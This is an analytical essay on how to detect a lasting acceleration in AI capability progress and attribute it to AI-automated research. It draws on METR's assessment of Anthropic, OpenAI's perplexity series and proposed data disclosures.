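|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 36% | 17% | 13% |
| 10% | 42% | 21% | 16% |
| 20% | 62% | 37% | 29% |
| 50% | 87% | 70% | 63% |

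METR's forecasters gave probabilities of 8% and 20% for a threefold acceleration at some point before 2029, so these figures are only a rough guide to the chance of a smaller acceleration at a particular time. They may also be out of date. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration at Anthropic. Someone who has read METR's report could reasonably start from a higher probability.

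If the test detects no break, the probability falls from 10% to just under 2%. Because the detection rate is so high, this result is more informative than a detection would be.

A second alarm from an independent series would raise the probability from 21% to 38%, and a third would raise it to 60%. Real series are rarely independent, because capability indices share many of their benchmarks, so the actual increase would be smaller.

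### A real acceleration that AI did not cause

Even when an acceleration is certainly real, it may come from larger training runs, faster hiring or a new method that people found. If there is a 21% chance that an alarm reflects a real acceleration, and AI causes half of all real accelerations, there is about a 10% chance that the alarm reflects one caused by AI.

Most accelerations will also have several causes, and AI's share depends on how the analyst defines it. METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but stressed that this share was very uncertain.

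If the old pace is 1, the new pace is 2, and AI supplied 80% of the increase, then the pace without that help would be 1.2, so AI multiplied it by 2 / 1.2 = 1.67. For AI alone to double the pace by this measure, with the same 80% share, the total would have to reach 2.67 times the old pace. AI had also helped before October 2025, and if it supplied a tenth of the old pace, the pace without any AI would now be 1.1 and AI would have multiplied it by about 1.8.

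The same findings can put Anthropic at its threshold or well below it, depending on whether the threshold covers the total pace of research or only AI's contribution to it. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read the report alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish responded that AI was speeding up research but that it was hard to say exactly how much. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised the company would publish its own assessment against the policy.

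### Size and duration

A doubled slope over one or two releases is weak evidence, because chance can easily produce it. Suppose an index rises 14 points a year, a company releases a model every two months, and scores typically fall within 1.2 points of the trend, as the records on Epoch's index do. Doubling the pace would add only 2.3 points to the gain between one release and the next, and the typical random error in that gain is 1.7 points. With no change in the trend, about one in 12 pairs of consecutive releases, or one pair every two years, would appear to show at least a doubling.

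More releases soon reduce this problem. With four releases over six months, the standard error of the slope is about 3 points a year, so random error is unlikely to raise the slope by 14 points a year.

It takes longer to rule out a single jump. The table compares a jump of 5.8 points, the size of the one Anthropic reported for Claude Mythos Preview, with a lasting increase in the slope from 14 to 28 points a year:

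| Months after the change | Points above the old trend, single jump | Points above the old trend, doubled slope |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.8 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| 8 | 5.8 | 9.3 |
| 12 | 5.8 | 14.0 |

After five months, the two give the same score. After eight, they differ by 3.5 points, which is barely more than the error of about 3 points on a single score. After a year, the gap is 8.2 points, which is hard to mistake for error.

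A year also allows time for a temporary boost to fade. In the earlier example, where research effort doubles once and the response is strong, the log growth rate of software progress averages about 1.5 times the old rate over the first year, but about 1.3 times over the second half of that year. An analyst should calculate the slope for the last six months separately to check for this fading. A ratio of 1.5 that still holds at the end of a year is better evidence of a faster trend than the ratio of 4.3 that Anthropic calculated from a single model.

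The size of a break helps to rule out ordinary investment as the cause. Building data centres faster could plausibly raise the log growth rate of software progress by a quarter. To double that rate, total research effort would have to grow 9x a year instead of 3x, and companies can't hire or buy chips that quickly for long. Ordinary investment may therefore explain a small rise that lasts, but luck or a single invention may still explain a large one that is brief.

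### A graded rule

These considerations suggest a rule in which each further piece of evidence supports a stronger conclusion:

| Evidence | Explanations it makes unlikely | Conclusion it supports |
|---|---|---|
| The slope doubles in one series over one or two releases | None | There may be a break, so check the data |
| The break also appears in a series with different tests or developers | Luck, a change in one index, one company catching up | Capability is probably rising faster |
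| The break survives correction for training compute, researchers and experiment compute | Larger training runs, hiring, new data centres | Software progress has probably sped up by more than its inputs explain |
| The higher slope lasts about a year and still holds in the last six months | A single jump, a boost that fades | The trend break is lasting |
| Gains traced to AI account for most of the increase | Human inventions | AI caused most of the acceleration |

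The second series should differ from the first as much as possible. A mathematics index and a general index that includes the same mathematics tests would probably show the same false break. A capability index is better paired with a measure of how well models predict text, because training for popular exams barely affects that measure.

The correction for inputs has to include post-training compute, and it should allow for older techniques that save more compute in larger training runs. If developers disclose too little to make either correction, the break has not met this condition, however large it looks.

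Tracing the gains to AI is the hardest part. If software progress went from 3x to 9x a year, AI would have to account for more than 0.55 log points a year, equivalent to about 55 savings the size of AlphaEvolve's. A list of AI discoveries would leave out the time researchers save, so a company would also need to compare teams working with and without AI. Surveys are a poor substitute for that comparison. According to Infobae, Anthropic's staff estimated in October that the latest internal model let them work up to 12 times as fast, and METR treated those answers as very weak evidence.

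A break could satisfy the whole rule without being self-sustaining.

### The breaks of 2024 and April 2026

The 2024 break does well on every condition except the last. It appears in several series and has lasted more than two years. Hiring and chip purchases can't explain it, though nobody outside the companies can fully correct for post-training compute. The most likely cause is reasoning training, which people invented when AI could do little research. The break was therefore probably a lasting acceleration, but there is no good reason to attribute it to AI.

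When Anthropic reported its break in April 2026, the evidence was one model on one company's index. Under the rule, that justified only checking the data. Results from the company's next public models suggested a single jump.

METR's autumn assessment strengthened the case, mainly because it included models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express reports that three of these finished training between July and October. Anthropic's own earlier calculation, which left out the newest of them, gave a ratio of 1.7, compared with METR's 1.9. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, which removes one of the main alternative explanations.

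However, METR's ratio ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the choices in the analysis, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It is only 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR also thinks that causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, and that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow, which would inflate the ratio.

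In November, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) provided a second series, the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models, for which lower is better. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that began to solve long-standing mathematical problems. Progress accelerated sharply in 2026, but OpenAI attributes this mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation.

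This series is a poor basis for a slope ratio. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4 had almost three years earlier, because OpenAI's progress in between came mostly from post-training. The slope over that period is close to zero, so almost any later improvement would be many times faster. He also reports a concern that the graph may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the graph's shape is an artefact of measurement, which Mowshowitz doubts but considers possible.

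The two companies' data together make it likely that capability is rising faster inside at least some leading laboratories. OpenAI's series does not separate the effect of better software from that of larger runs. METR dates the start of Anthropic's acceleration to about a year ago, but much of the evidence that it is more than a one-time jump comes from the last few months. The attribution to AI depends on METR's judgement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

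### Whether a year is too long to wait

An objection to waiting is that more progress happens in the meantime if the pace has accelerated. A year of waiting allows two years' worth of progress at twice the old pace, and five years' worth at five times. Reviews add further delay. METR published its verdict on Anthropic's mid-July models on 5 November, almost four months later, when the company had already trained their successors.

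A feedback loop might also raise the slope only modestly for most of that year. In the closing loop simulated earlier, the slope ratio was only 1.5 after 12 months. A company that waited for the ratio to stay above 2 for a year would learn of the loop very late.

It takes a year to conclude that a trend break is lasting, but developers and governments need not wait that long to act. If an alarm has a 21% chance of reflecting a real acceleration, a precaution is worth taking when its downsides are less than about a fifth of the harm it would prevent if the acceleration is real. A single alarm might justify an outside review or an early start on safeguards. A long halt to development might require more evidence or a larger possible harm.

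An analyst could also measure the slope twice, six months apart, to help tell a fading boost from a closing feedback loop before the year is over. A company with internal data could shorten the wait further by retraining models without the improvements that AI found.

Limits on capability offer another way to avoid the delay. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes shared thresholds based on perplexity and other evaluations, with developers showing that they have sufficient safeguards before they go further. A model reaches such a threshold on a particular day, and nobody has to agree on why. However, Pachocki expects important new abilities at log-perplexities of about 0.68 to 0.70 without knowing what they will be, so it is hard to say where the limits should be. We would also still need the rate of progress to estimate how soon the next model will reach the next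 limit.

### Data that would sharpen the rule

A few figures would do more to settle these questions than further analysis of public scores:

| Data | What an analyst could do with it |
|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier models since 2024, including post-training | Separate better software from larger runs |
| Growth of algorithmic efficiency inside each laboratory | Measure the slope directly |
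| Research spending on people, data, experiments and AI labour | Calculate how much acceleration the inputs explain |
| Share of technical advances that AI produced | Estimate how much of the increase came from AI |
| Scores and completion dates of unreleased models | Detect a break before the models become public |

Cunningham and colleagues ask for figures on efficiency, spending and technical advances, which they think companies could publish. The measures that Chan and colleagues propose include headcount, compute and spending, which companies could track fairly easily, and researchers' time, which would take somewhat more work to record.

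Figures on research activity alone would be less useful. OpenAI reports that its researchers are writing code and running experiments faster, but warns that such figures are hard to interpret. As AI takes over some tasks, the tasks it can't do take up more of researchers' time and hold back progress.

McCandlish defended Anthropic's redactions by arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster, worsening the risks METR was studying. But total training compute or a breakdown of spending reveals much less than a description of a new method. For the more sensitive figures, Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect reports in confidence and, where possible, publish industry totals. These could show whether inputs explain an acceleration across the industry, though not whether one company had crossed its own threshold.
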